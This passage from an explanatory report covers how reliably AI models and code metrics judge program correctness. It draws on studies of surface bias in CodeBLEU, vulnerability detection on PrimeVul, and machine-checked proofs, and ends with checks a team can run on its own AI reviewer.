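Resemblance can also skew the scores from software that researchers use to grade code. Several popular measures compare a program with a reference solution without running either. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) tested four of them, including CodeBLEU, which 93 papers used between 2021 and 2025.

One example is a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same backwards. The function compares each letter with its counterpart at the other end and returns false if they differ. Changing `!=` to `==` makes it return false if they match, so it gives wrong answers even though its text is 99% similar to the original code. A third version, which reverses the word and checks whether the result is the same word, is correct, but its text is only 48% similar to the original code.

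Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL, a benchmark of 3,117 pairs whose appearance and behaviour disagree in this way. They ran each pair on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs to measure how often the outputs matched. On these pairs, the four measures' average error was about two and a half times as large as on ordinary pairs. A team that uses such a measure to grade fixes may reward a fix for looking like the expected one. The problem extends to reviews themselves. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and found that few evaluations run any code.

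### Security faults

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Early studies of vulnerability detection seemed to show pure template matching. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six models trained to detect vulnerabilities, which reached up to 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark. When given vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, the models did worse than random guessing on average.

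Training on rewritten code did not solve the problem. The models regained about two thirds of the accuracy they had lost when the test code was rewritten in the same way as the training code, but none when it was rewritten differently. They had apparently learned to ignore only the kind of rewriting they were trained on.

Here too, wrong labels account for part of the failure, since no reviewer can tell which function in a pair is vulnerable if neither is. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 50 functions labeled vulnerable in Risse and Böhme's pairs and found that only 36% were vulnerable.

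Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. In their checks, at least 86% of its vulnerability labels were right, and no vulnerable function appears in both the training and the test data. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that labels every function safe would score 97%. The researchers also used F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the vulnerabilities and most of its alarms are right. StarCoder2, trained on an older collection, had an F1 of 68.3% on that collection and 3.1% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised the latter to only 18.1%.

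GPT-4, writing out its steps, judged both functions in a PrimeVul pair correctly 12.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. In 54.3% of pairs, it called both functions vulnerable. GPT-4 may have failed to understand the repair, but Ding and colleagues point out that the task may be impossible when models see only the function, because its safety often depends on code elsewhere that checks its input first.

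These results are dated, but missing context still seems to matter. *SecCodePRM* (2026) gave models incomplete code to check for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b found only a moderate share of them. In Mahmud's tests, the same model was given whole designs with their specifications and missed 1.8% of the faults. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

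The strongest recent models can find bugs in software that is in use. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found and patched bugs in open-source libraries while trying to prove the libraries secure. A list of bugs found does not give a false acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many bugs remain, and the proofs address that problem.

### What tests and proofs add

Running a program on an input settles what it does on that input, whether or not anyone understands the program. The weakness of tests is the inputs they leave out. If a fault shows up on a share s of possible inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

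(1 − s)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 input in 1,000, a thousand random tests will miss it 37% of the time. Faults at numeric limits often affect far fewer inputs, but a reviewer who suspects one can test the right input directly.

A proof can cover every input at once. In a machine-checked proof, someone states a property of the program in a formal language and gives a chain of steps that leads to it. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a model found the steps by careful analysis, by recalling a similar proof or by trial and error.

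Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

A proof establishes only the property that somebody chose to state. The proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, but not that the library computes the right results. A poorly chosen property can also leave a fault undetected. The faulty greatest-common-divisor function never returns on nearly every input, so one could prove that it gives the right answer whenever it returns. Somebody still has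 to understand what the program is for and notice that the proof also needs to show that it stops.

### Checks a team can run on its own reviewer

The best test material is a team's own private code, using faults that its programmers missed at first. The team can pair each faulty version with the repaired one and show the model one version at a time, together with the requirement. This gives both error rates for accidental faults in code that the model is unlikely to have seen. The team can then put those rates and its own share of faulty submissions into the formula for wrong rejections.

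Small samples give little information about rare mistakes. If a model accepts none of n faulty programs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false acceptance rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 10% for 30 programs and 1% for 300.

The team can test whether the reviewer relies on templates by putting a new fault into a familiar routine, such as binary search, and checking whether the fault lowers accuracy more there than in a disguised copy. The team should ask about each program several times before rewriting it, to separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation in the reviewer's answers.

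The prompt should ask for the reasoning before the verdict. Because GPT-4.1 missed more faults when it reasoned first, the team should measure both error rates again after the change. Each rejection should come with an input on which the program fails, so that a person or a script can run the submitted program on it before anyone looks at a proposed fix. The objection has no support if the output is right, but a wrong output shows that the reviewer has found a fault, even in a program that everyone believed to be correct.

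Asking a second model is more useful than asking the same model repeatedly. When Mahmud put the same question five times to each of three models, each gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94% of the designs, so a majority vote changed little. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 designs and were right about 217 of those, leaving nine disagreements for a simulator to settle.
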